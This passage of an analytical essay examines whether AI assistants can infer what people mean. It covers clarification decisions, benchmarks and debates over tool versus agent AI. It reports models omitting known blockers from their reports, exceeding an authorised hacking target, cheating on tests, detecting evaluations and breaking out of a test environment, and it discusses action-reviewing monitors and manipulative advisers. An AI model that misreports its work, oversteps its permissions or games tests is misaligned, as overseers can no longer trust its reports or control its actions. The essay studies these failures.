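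Finding the best strategies is still hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent who can't observe part of the situation. This is much easier than the general problem of coordinating players with private information, but still intractable to solve exactly in general. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's quick solution works only for a special class of games in which a single action can identify the goal. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used at most about ten possible goals, whereas its own environment has around 10⁴⁰⁰.

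The assistant may also get little feedback. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers repeated games in which the human's preference can change between rounds. The assistant learns how good its action was but never observes the preference, so it can't work out how good the alternatives would have been.

### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant that can talk can learn the goal more directly by asking, but each question takes up some of the person's time. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard rule from decision theory to this tradeoff. The assistant first works out the expected value of the best action it could take now. For each possible answer to a question, it then works out how its beliefs would change and the expected value of the best action it could take given those beliefs. It averages these values, weighted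 by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of acting now to get the value of the question. The assistant should ask if this value exceeds the burden of asking.

In the server example, suppose the lead would value each action as follows.

| Action | If she wants builds deleted | If she wants files archived | If she wants a disk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the builds | 10 | −20 | −20 | −5.4 |
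| Archive old files | 6 | 10 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Add a disk | 2 | 2 | 10 | 3.2 |

The expected values use the posteriors from the earlier table. Without asking, the assistant should archive the files because a mistaken deletion would do so much harm, even though the lead most probably wants the builds deleted. If it asks which of the three she wants and gets a clear answer, it can always achieve 10, so asking raises the expected value by 3.4. If the interruption subtracts 1 from the value to her, the assistant should still ask.

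A narrower question, "May I delete the old builds?", is worth less. If the lead says yes, the assistant achieves a value of 10. If she says no, archiving is the best choice, with an expected value of 7.1. The average is 8.5, so this question is worth about 2. A question is worth nothing if its answer wouldn't change what the assistant does, even if the assistant would learn a lot about the lead.

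Whether the assistant should ask depends as much on the stakes as on the uncertainty. If every value in the table were a tenth as large, the three-way question would be worth only 0.34, and the assistant should act without asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) predicts the same pattern in people, with uncertainty prompting more questions when mistakes are serious.

Acting first and letting the person correct the result can also be better than asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in its method. Suppose the assistant can archive the files and undo this without loss, and that each correction the lead makes lowers the value by 1, the same as answering a question. She would need to correct it 63 percent of the time, so the expected value is about 9.4. Asking first gives 9, because she always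 has to answer. Acting first works only if she notices the mistake while the assistant can still undo it, which rules out deleting the builds first.

### Working out what to ask

To apply this rule, the assistant needs a list of possible intents with their probabilities. It also has to predict how the lead would answer under each intent and estimate how much she would mind each mistake. Each step involves inferring things about her that she hasn't said.

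Dong and colleagues get these estimates from a language model. They ask it how probable each intent is, limit the questions to yes-or-no or multiple choice, and have it predict how someone with each intent would answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that nobody can list every intent a person could express in words, so they have a model propose a few and score how well each fits the conversation. Both methods can improve a model's decisions about when to ask, but they depend on a model that is already fairly good at inferring intent.

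The client's footage shows what happens when something is missing from the list. If the assistant hasn't considered that the footage might be the only copy, it sees no value in asking about it. It could ask a general question, such as "Is there anything I shouldn't touch?", without suspecting any particular problem. But the lead may not think of the footage when she answers.

As Rogero pointed out, her reply may be ambiguous too. If she says "just the old stuff", the assistant still has to work out how old she means and whether a finished project counts.

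Asking can still save a great deal of computation. Twenty yes-or-no background goals have more than a million combinations, but 20 well-chosen questions would identify the right one. In terms of Shahaf and Amir's human-assisted machine, the assistant computes less and the human answers more questions. But identifying one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals would take about 1,329 yes-or-no questions, even if they were perfectly chosen. No user would answer that many, so the assistant has to infer most of the goal itself.

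Asking the lead questions reduces what the assistant has to know about her aims more than what it has to know about the world. She can tell it whether she wants a new disk, but she may not know that the footage has no backup. The assistant has to find that out and see why it matters before it can ask her the right question.

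## What language models show about the link

Researchers can test whether understanding instructions and general capability go together more directly in language models than in people. Nearly everyone who can interpret an office request also has general intelligence, but developers have released hundreds of models, whose abilities range from losing track of a paragraph to settling open conjectures. If following instructions depends on general capability, the two should rise together across models, and no weak model should interpret open-ended requests well.

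### Scores that rise together

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety measure anything other than general capability. They calculated a capability score for 26 chat models from their results on 12 standard tests, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and everyday physical reasoning. The score was the weighted combination of the 12 results that varied most between models. It captured 70.8 percent of the variation, because models that did well on one test mostly did well on the rest. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

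The researchers compared this capability score with two measures of how well models do what users want. MT-Bench consists of 80 questions with follow-ups, and another language model grades the answers. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The rank correlation with capability was 0.787 for MT-Bench and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, where 1 means that two measures rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so MT-Bench behaved like another capability test.

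However, neither measure isolates intent inference. Someone who asks for a proof will vote for the correct one, so a model that understood the request but made an algebra mistake will lose. Ren and colleagues mention a similar argument, that because people prefer smarter models, training a model to give people what they prefer makes it smarter in general. The sample is also only 26 models, so the true correlation for MT-Bench could be anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.9. Some of the models come from the same family, which weakens the evidence further.

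Training scale could also explain the correlation, because larger training runs might improve instruction following and capability separately. Ren and colleagues had estimates of training compute, the number of calculations used in training, for 21 of the models. Compute correlated with MT-Bench at 0.798 and with Chatbot Arena at 0.615, almost exactly as strongly as capability did.

If compute correlates with MT-Bench at *a* and with capability at *b*, and nothing else connects the two, they will correlate with each other at about *ab*. Suppose *b* is 0.9. Compute alone would then produce a correlation of 0.718, which is most of the observed 0.787. The correlation that remains after allowing for compute is

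(0.787 − *ab*) / √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)],

or about 0.26. With 21 models, it would have to exceed roughly 0.44 before researchers could rule out chance by the usual standard.

This doesn't show that instruction following is independent of capability. More compute may improve instruction following by making a model more capable, and if so, controlling for compute would remove that effect. Gevers and Daelemans's comparison of commonsense and language tasks has the same limitation, because it controlled for model size.

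*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, gives figures for much stronger models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. FrontierCode grades whether a change to real software is good enough for the project's maintainers to accept. The last column covers computer tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to provoke misbehaviour.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Misaligned outcomes (lower is better) |
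|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 53.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 50.9% | 9.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 53.5% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 47.5% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 53.4% | 11.5% |

The mathematics scores differ by up to 24 points and the FrontierCode scores by only 6. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.05, while the correlation between mathematics and avoiding misaligned outcomes is about 0.62. Five models are far too few to support either figure. All five are also very capable, which could hide a relationship that weaker models would reveal, just as height seems to matter little among professional basketball players. But the table shows that the model with the best mathematics score need not be the best at writing code that maintainers want. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, describes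 the same unevenness on a combined index run by the research group Epoch AI, where Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trails it on software engineering by 164 to 167.

### Small models that do as they are told

Researchers can learn more by changing one ability and seeing what happens to the other. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text, and trained it further on examples of good responses and people's rankings of its answers. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

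The original model had far more knowledge, but it might respond to a question by writing several similar questions, since text on the internet often continues that way. A modest amount of extra training fixed this in a model less than a hundredth the size. So treating a sentence as a request and responding to it takes very little general capability, but this is only part of faithful intent inference. The small model would have responded to the team lead's message about the server, but nothing suggests that it would have thought about the client's footage.

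Capability can also make up for a lack of training as an assistant. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models, which have had no such training, scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models. Across the base models, the correlation between capability and MT-Bench score was 0.642.

The most widely used tests of instruction following measure something narrower still. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues at Google introduced in 2023, contains about 500 prompts with requirements that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using a certain keyword at least three times. This makes scoring objective and inexpensive, since no human or second model has to judge the answers. But a program can check only requirements that someone specified in advance, so it misses the unstated limits that are part of intent. An assistant asked to report its work on the server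 in exactly three bullet points, with no commas, would get full marks for following that format even if the report said it had deleted the only copy of the footage.

A low score can be equally misleading. Almost any model can interpret "use exactly 400 words", so one that writes 412 has failed at counting. People also state rules they would happily waive. If the lead asks for a summary in under 50 words, but the summary needs 55 to mention that a disk is failing, she would prefer the longer version, which the program would mark wrong.

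Models can even learn the particular rules a test uses. Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built IFBench from 58 new checkable constraints and found that most models generalised poorly to them, having overfitted to the small set in existing tests. A small model that scores well on IFEval may therefore have learned to obey only two dozen kinds of formatting rule. That ability has little bearing on the prerequisite claim, which concerns requests whose requirements the model has to work out.

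### Strong solvers that miss what people wanted

It is easier to find the reverse separation, where a model solves hard problems that require little intent inference. A FrontierMath problem states everything the solver needs and has an answer that a program can check, so it leaves almost no intent to infer, whereas ordinary office work leaves much more unstated. GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

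Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results against the standard Epoch sets for its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of capability. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

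A model could fall short in this way because it misread what Epoch wanted, because it understood but lacked the skill, or because it understood and had the skill but did something else. Particular mistakes sometimes show which of these happened, though percentages don't. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes several mistakes from an earlier round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the grading criteria.

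In one of them, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra failed to notice that its own setup had caused the result, which is a weakness in execution. This is hard to read as a misunderstanding of the request, because anyone who asks for an experiment wants the results to reflect what is being studied, and there is no sign that Astra thought otherwise.

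Claude Fable 5.1's failure to match Epoch's graphics is harder to classify. It had many examples to work from but still produced a chart too crowded to communicate anything, whereas Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. Fable may not have inferred from the examples that Epoch values simplicity, or it may have known this but been unable to judge by eye when a chart is too full. Someone could test which by showing Fable both charts and asking which one Epoch would publish. If it chose the designer's, it had understood the standard but couldn't meet it. Models often preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests they would choose wrongly at least some of the time. A wrong choice would look like a failure to infer what Epoch counts as good, though a model that was merely biased towards its own style would make the same choice.

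Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that involved judgement or picking up patterns from examples. They had to drop a basic charting task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. We would expect this gap between task types if inferring intent were part of the difficulty, but open-ended tasks are also harder to carry out, and harder to practise during training because nobody can grade them automatically.

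FrontierCode gives a better view of execution. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built it at the AI company Cognition to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's change into the project, not just whether the code works (*Introducing FrontierCode*). As Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, an agent receives a copy of a project and a description of one problem. The grade depends on hidden tests and on criteria that a maintainer wrote, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, tidy style and respect for the project's conventions. The description typically leaves out most of these criteria, because experienced contributors know them or look them up in the surrounding code.

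GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3 percent on the 100 hardest tasks. OpenAI had given it a message telling it to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated clean-up, read the project's instructions, follow established conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". The message stated in general terms what the maintainers wanted, which Astra might otherwise have had to infer, yet it still missed nearly half the available score. Part of that shortfall could come from misreading intent about a specific project, such as which of two existing styles a maintainer prefers. The rest must come from execution. Cognition released a harder version, FrontierCode 2.0, in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison the following month, at 49.1 percent.

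AI agents' failures on paid freelance work seem to come mostly from execution. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 percent. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are well defined and relatively self-contained, which leaves less to infer than a normal job does. A reader who commented on Hong and colleagues' post reported that 45.6 percent of the failures involved work below a professional standard and another 35.7 percent involved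 incomplete or malformed files, neither of which sounds like a misunderstanding of the client.

OpenAI found a different kind of failure in GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work (OpenAI safety documentation, relayed in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). For instance, an agent might find that a file it needed was missing and not mention this in its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

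Weak execution can't explain these omissions, because a model that has just run into a missing file can easily write a sentence about it. That leaves misread intent and unwillingness. Perhaps the model thought the user wanted a finished report without excuses, or perhaps its training rewarded reports that sounded complete, regardless of what it could infer about the user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This fits either explanation, since an instruction can tell the model what users want or give more weight to something it already knew. Asking the model what the user intended, as METR did with o3, could help distinguish the two explanations. If GPT-6.2 Astra answered that users would certainly want to hear about the missing file, it had inferred their intent correctly.

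OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra also succeeded more often on a related test of writing exploits, at 42.4 percent against Sol's 30.3 percent. Both models could see the limits of the task, so Astra probably stayed within them more because of what its training led it to do than because it better understood what the testers meant.

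These results show that a model can be excellent at solving stated problems and still unreliable at delivering what people want. They count against the assumption that a capable system will automatically interpret instructions reliably, unless a model that can't plan a pilot experiment is considered not yet generally capable. They are consistent with the claim that intent inference requires general capability, because that claim allows a capable model to infer intent poorly.

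### Requests with something missing

Researchers can study inference more directly by removing information from a request. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang et al., 2025) examined requirements that developers leave out of their application prompts. Models met an unstated requirement by default 41.1 percent of the time. When the developer changed the model or the wording, performance on underspecified prompts was twice as likely to get worse, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. A model that had worked out what users needed would probably keep providing it after a small change in wording, so these drops suggest that the defaults had matched the requirements by luck.

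Yang and colleagues also found that longer lists of requirements did not reliably improve results, because models had trouble following many requirements at once and some requirements conflicted. At least with models from that period, a developer couldn't replace the hard problem of inferring intent with the easier one of following instructions just by writing more.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how models perform when they can ask about missing details. It took real software problems with full descriptions and replaced each description with a summary that left out important details. Agents worked from the full description, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who knew the missing details and would answer questions. Interacting with the user improved performance by up to 74 percent over the summary alone, so the models could make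 good use of answers. But they were poor at telling a complete description from an incomplete one, which means they won't know when to ask.

The result distinguishes using an answer from noticing that information is missing, two skills that are easily confused. Using an answer mostly requires understanding a clear sentence. To notice that information is missing, the agent must compare the request with everything a person might need to specify, and, as Fodor argued, anything may be relevant. The newer agents in AM-Bench also seldom asked for clarification.

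A longer conversation doesn't necessarily help. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), simulated users planning trips start with vague goals and reveal their preferences gradually, often indirectly. For example, a user who mentions an early meeting after landing may want a flight the night before. On average, the models gave answers that met all of the user's preferences only 20 percent of the time, and even the best model uncovered fewer than 30 percent of the preferences by asking. Another language model writes the simulated users' replies, and it may hint at preferences more or less clearly than people do.

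Newer models may be better at this. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra works out minor missing details from context and saves its questions for matters that could affect the result. While it waits for a reply in Codex, it can carry on with any work that the reply won't affect. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters and waits before making consequential decisions. This is close to what the theory of when to ask recommends. OpenAI also says that earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and forgot the original request, a failure that rarely appears in tests with only one instruction. The announcement gives examples of Astra's questions but no figures for how often it asks when it should, or avoids asking when it can find the answer itself.

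These experiments, together with the low scores on unstated limits in Implicit Intelligence, show that the tested models were far from reliably inferring intent in open-ended tasks. They also suggest that inference could improve without greater general capability. The Ambig-SWE agents had the skill to solve many more problems than they did and lacked only a few facts that the user would have given them.

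### The genie coefficient

In July 2026, in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a general measure of such failures. They argue that major benchmarks measure what AI can do and neglect whether it does what people mean. The genie coefficient would measure the distance between what a user asked for and what the system did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. The name plays on the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality.

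The essay describes two ways an agent can behave like a genie. It may fulfil the words of a request in a way the user never intended, as Dionysus did when he granted Midas's wish for everything he touched to turn to gold. An agent asked to stop spam calls, for example, might change the user's phone number. Or the agent may achieve exactly what the user wanted but do damage on the way, like the golem of Prague. An agent asked for a concert ticket might rent thousands of servers to pose as buyers in the online queue, getting the ticket but crowding out everyone else. A single task can go wrong in both ways. Schneier and Raghavan exclude ordinary errors, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, and cases in which an outsider has tricked the agent.

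They suggest building each test around a tempting choice that satisfies the wording of the request but that a reasonable person would reject. Testers could also put the same request into several settings where different actions are reasonable. The agent should work in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools it can misuse and some tasks it can't complete honestly, because a test reveals little if the agent has no opportunity to misbehave. The score should reflect the agent's worst behaviour and weight failures by the harm they would do. It should also penalise stalling, refusals and excessive questions, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by never doing anything.

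Schneier and Raghavan also want to test the same model in several harnesses to find out which limits restrain it. OpenAI's figures show how much the harness can matter. Adding a program that reviews actions before they happen cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes on computer tasks from 22.0 to 4.3 percent, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.4 to 1.8 percent. The review lowered Sol's rate by stopping some of its actions, not by improving its understanding of its users.

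Commenters on the essay raised practical problems. One thought a sealed copy of a real system was unrealistic, citing an incident that month in which OpenAI's models, running with safeguards off in a security test, broke out of their test environment and attacked the model repository Hugging Face. Another pointed out that an AI system has far too many possible courses of action to test, and may soon be able to recognise a test. A third argued that users should answer for more than the plain intent of their requests, because anyone who chooses an unreliable tool is responsible for what it does.

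The genie coefficient is a promising measure of harm to users, but it is less suitable for deciding whether intent inference takes general capability, because it combines inference with motivation. An agent that hacks an airline to book a seat may have failed to infer that its user would object, or it may have inferred this and gone ahead anyway, as o3 did when it cheated on METR's tests. The coefficient scores both cases the same. The claim that no benchmark measures whether AI does what people mean is too strong, given the work on unstated limits and underspecified requests. Schneier and Raghavan are right, though, that nothing yet connects these efforts.

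### What a sound measure would need

A test of intent inference has to measure the assistant's interpretation separately from its actions. In the server example, testers could show an assistant several complete plans for freeing up space, have it predict which ones the team lead would accept, and then let it do the job in a separate run. An assistant that predicts she would accept deleting the footage has misread her, while one that predicts she would reject that plan but deletes the footage anyway has a problem with motivation or attention.

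The wording of the questions matters because models may apply what they know only when asked about it directly, as in Wu and colleagues' tests. The question "Would she mind losing the only copy of the footage?" reveals what the assistant was supposed to notice. Testers would have to present the plans neutrally, with many harmless deletions around the harmful one, and leave the assistant to find out that no other copy exists.

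The correct answers should come from the people who gave the instructions, because the intent is theirs. A panel of reasonable people is a fair substitute when nothing is known about the speaker. But if the lead's old messages show that she always archives build outputs instead of deleting them, a panel's view that old builds are disposable would be the wrong standard. Speakers may rationalise whatever the assistant did, and recording their judgments of a range of plans before it starts would reduce this problem.

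Matched pairs, like those in the Winograd Schema Challenge and in Li and colleagues' questions about the car wash, would help to rule out habits that look like understanding. The same message could arrive on two servers, one where the footage has a backup and one where it doesn't. An assistant that never deletes video would be right when there is no backup but too cautious when there is one, so it should get credit only if it handles both cases correctly. In other pairs, the files could show what the lead meant in one case but not the other, so the assistant would have to investigate in the first and ask in the second.

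The number of test cases needed depends on how low an error rate testers want to establish. To be 95 percent confident that an assistant's error rate is below 1 percent, they need 299 independent cases without a mistake, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is less than 0.05. For an error rate below 0.1 percent, they need 2,995. Any mistake raises these numbers. Implicit Intelligence has 205 scenarios and AM-Bench has 48 tasks, which is enough to reveal frequent failures, but even after a perfect score on either, an error rate of 1 percent would still be quite possible.

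Those calculations also assume that the cases are a random sample of the instructions the assistant will receive. A benchmark full of deliberate traps, like the one Schneier and Raghavan propose, finds weaknesses efficiently but doesn't measure how often they would matter in ordinary use. For open-ended tasks, no list of instructions stays representative for long, so testers would need to keep collecting new ones from real use. They would also need to make the tests hard to distinguish from real use. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. If an assistant is careful only when its input looks like a test, its results will overstate how faithful it is.

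A study with these features could finally test the prerequisite claim if it included small and specialised models and measured their general capability on separate tasks. A single model would refute the claim if it inferred people's intentions correctly 99 percent of the time, across subjects nobody chose in advance, but did badly at mathematics, planning and programming. A strong correlation across a thousand models would not prove the claim, because developers have mostly tried to improve all of these abilities at once.

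## Whether a tool that takes open-ended instructions can be narrow

Developers often describe an assistant as a narrow tool, which can mean any of three things:

- Narrow in competence: the system lacks abilities outside its domain. To check this, testers remove its restrictions, coax it as skilfully as they can and see what else it can do.
- Narrow in permissions: the system may have other abilities, but software or people stop it from using them. Testers check which files, accounts and tools it can reach, and try to get past the barriers.
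- Narrow in aims: the system isn't trying to bring about anything beyond completing its task. Nobody can read this off a program directly, so testers have to watch what it does when it could gain something outside the task.

| | Competence | Permissions | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow. It evaluates chess positions and can do nothing else. | Narrow. It returns a move. | Narrow. It looks for good moves in the current game. |
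| Dedicated translation service | Narrow, though it may draw on wide knowledge. It can only turn one text into another. | Narrow. It returns a text. | Narrow. It has nothing left to do once it has translated the text. |
| Coding assistant built on a general language model | Broad. The same model can draft a contract or plan a holiday. | Depends on the settings. It may reach one project or the whole office network. | Uncertain. Testers have only its behaviour to go on. |

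The chess engine is narrow in every sense, but it takes no open-ended instructions. A parent can't ask it to lose convincingly to a nervous child. The translation service accepts text on any subject, but the instruction is always to translate it. If a customer pastes in "delete the client's footage", the service should return that sentence in German. Only the coding assistant has to work out what people want from whatever they type.

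An assistant that acts on open-ended instructions must foresee consequences in almost any field, so its competence can't be entirely narrow. Proposals for safe general-purpose tools therefore rely mostly on limiting the tools' permissions or aims.

### Tools that only advise

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of MIRI under its earlier name. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share their first step:

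1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D.
2. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including A's likely effects and the alternatives. An agent carries out A.

A programmer who can separate these steps can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought this would work even for a "tool-AGI" far more intelligent than people. Such a tool would have broad competence but narrow permissions, because it could only display results. He also held that its aims would be narrow, since neither step includes an instruction to maximise anything in the world, and it would have no reason to trick its user. If it needed more data, it could explain why and suggest how to collect them.

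A tool for open-ended questions needs a general language interface, unlike Google Maps, whose users enter a destination and a few preferences. In Karnofsky's sketch of such a tool, which Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), the program constructs its measure of success from the user's request with "a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". The design therefore assumes that intent inference is already solved.

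Yudkowsky identified four components that the sketch leaves unexplained: understanding what the user values, predicting what actions will do, choosing a plan without checking every possible one, and explaining the plan to the user. The last is harder than it looks. If a plan relies on a DNA sequence to produce a protein that cures cancer, people can't confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. Requiring the plan to be understandable leads to other problems. In a commenter's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is near and unavoidable, and it predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

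Yudkowsky concluded that "just make suggestions" is "just more English", and that building a safe adviser would take much the same skills as building a safe agent. Language models have since weakened part of this objection by supplying usable but unreliable versions of all four components. But the patient's case is a failure of intent inference, which would be just as bad in a tool as in an agent.

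Advising is still safer than acting, but only when the user can recognise a mistake. If the server assistant has no permission to delete files and only lists folders to delete, the team lead can cross out the one labelled with the client's name. But if the footage is in a folder called "export_old_2", she may approve the list without noticing.

### Broad knowledge for bounded tasks

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes replacing the idea of a single general agent with "comprehensive AI services", in which AI systems perform many separate tasks, including developing new services. Together they could eventually do anything people want done, though no single service would need goals beyond its own task.

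His main example is translation. An ideal translator would know psychology, history, chemistry and much else, but it would still only turn one string of text into another. In 2016, for example, Google trained one network on 12 language pairs, using the same number of parameters (278 million) as a network for a single pair. The network represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whichever language they came from. It had acquired something like knowledge of meaning but used it only to translate. Nobody had to define translation formally, because the training data and the scoring set the limits of the task.

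Drexler therefore relies mainly on narrow aims. He is right that broad knowledge doesn't by itself make a system pursue broad goals. The translation example is weaker support for narrow competence because, unlike a network trained only on translation, a general language model told to translate can apply its knowledge to other tasks as soon as its instructions change.

Drexler's services need a general language interface. His list of tasks for advanced AI includes interpreting human requests and asking for clarification, and he recommends assuming that developers will have systems that understand language effectively. In his design for an engineering service, a conversational layer turns the client's words, sketches and gestures into informal concepts, and another layer turns those into technical specifications. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them.

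Only the outer layers have to interpret open-ended requests, so the core could be narrow in competence. The team lead's assistant could have a similar structure, with a general interpreter that can't touch any files and a small program that only moves old build outputs. This would work well for a known list of jobs. For open-ended tasks, the interpreter would need a program for almost anything the lead might ask, and the programs together would be general even though each one was narrow.

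Drexler also addresses the worry that an adviser would manipulate its clients. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the client accepts it, plan B is worth 8, and a rejected plan is worth nothing. The client is 50 percent likely to accept A and 90 percent likely to accept B. An adviser that maximises results recommends B, because its expected value is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, compared with 0.5 × 10 = 5 for A. It would also gain by exaggerating a plan's benefits so that the client is more likely to accept it. Drexler suggests scoring advice only by how well it would turn out *if accepted*. The adviser then recommends A and gains nothing from persuasion. This scoring rule doesn't help with the patient in Yudkowsky's reply, because the answer scores well if the patient believes it. Drexler acknowledges that avoiding such answers depends on the quality of the options and how the system assesses them. He also expects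 competition to favour advisers that tell people what they want to hear.

### Understanding without acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) take the separation of knowledge from aims further by proposing a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. The system is meant to have narrow aims and permissions, since it answers questions and pursues no goal in the world, but the broadest possible knowledge.

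Even predictions can influence events, as when a forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the Scientist AI what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist, so that it can't make its own predictions come true. They also argue that more computing power would make the system safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training problem. This is still a research plan, and experiments haven't yet shown whether a system this capable would stay free of goals.

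One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that estimates the probability of various harms before an agent acts and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A guardrail against a fixed list of harms would not need a general language interface, because engineers could write the questions in advance. For the server request, however, the question is whether the team lead would object to a particular deletion, and answering it requires inferring intent. The guardrail can infer intent without having any aims of its own.

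Bengio and colleagues also list ways to make agents less dangerous, which use different senses of "narrow". Developers can limit an agent's competence by restricting its knowledge to one field, or they can limit what it is permitted to do. They can also limit how far ahead it plans, which makes elaborate schemes harder whatever its aims are.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would let developers build powerful tools that lack at least one of these. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow, and it doesn't need a general language interface. A system that answers questions on any subject is general and needs such an interface, and its safety depends on limiting what it does unprompted. An office assistant that accepts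 any request and carries it out unsupervised comes close to the combination he wants developers to avoid.

In late 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set out a related aim he called "humanist superintelligence". He favours systems that far exceed people in particular domains, such as medical diagnosis, and that work within firm limits. But the diagnostic system Microsoft had presented earlier that year coordinated general-purpose language models to do a narrow job. A medical system that takes structured test results could avoid a general language interface, but one that talks to patients needs to understand whatever they say about their lives, since a patient who asks for "something that won't make me drowsy" may drive a lorry.

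### Pressure to let tools act

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will abandon tools because agents are more useful and more intelligent.

Needing a person's approval limits how useful a faster AI can be. If approval takes up a fraction h of the time a job needs, making the AI faster can speed up the whole job by a factor of at most 1/h. When approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed. People also contribute less as the system improves. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the human partner was valuable at first, but by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People who trust a tool also check it less, so their approval becomes weaker protection as the tool becomes more capable.

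Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. He replied that anyone who released a powerful agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore a theory of safe agents too, so society would have to stop such people by other means. He also thought that tools should be the default because practically all software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without waiting for approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture automatically. The market has since favoured software that acts, such as coding assistants that edit files and run commands. An advice-only tool may still be possible, but a developer who relies on one has to expect users to want more.

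On intelligence, Gwern argues that a system learns better when it can choose what to do. It can pick informative examples, run experiments and use more computation on hard cases. Because an agent can decline to act, it can also do anything a tool can, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

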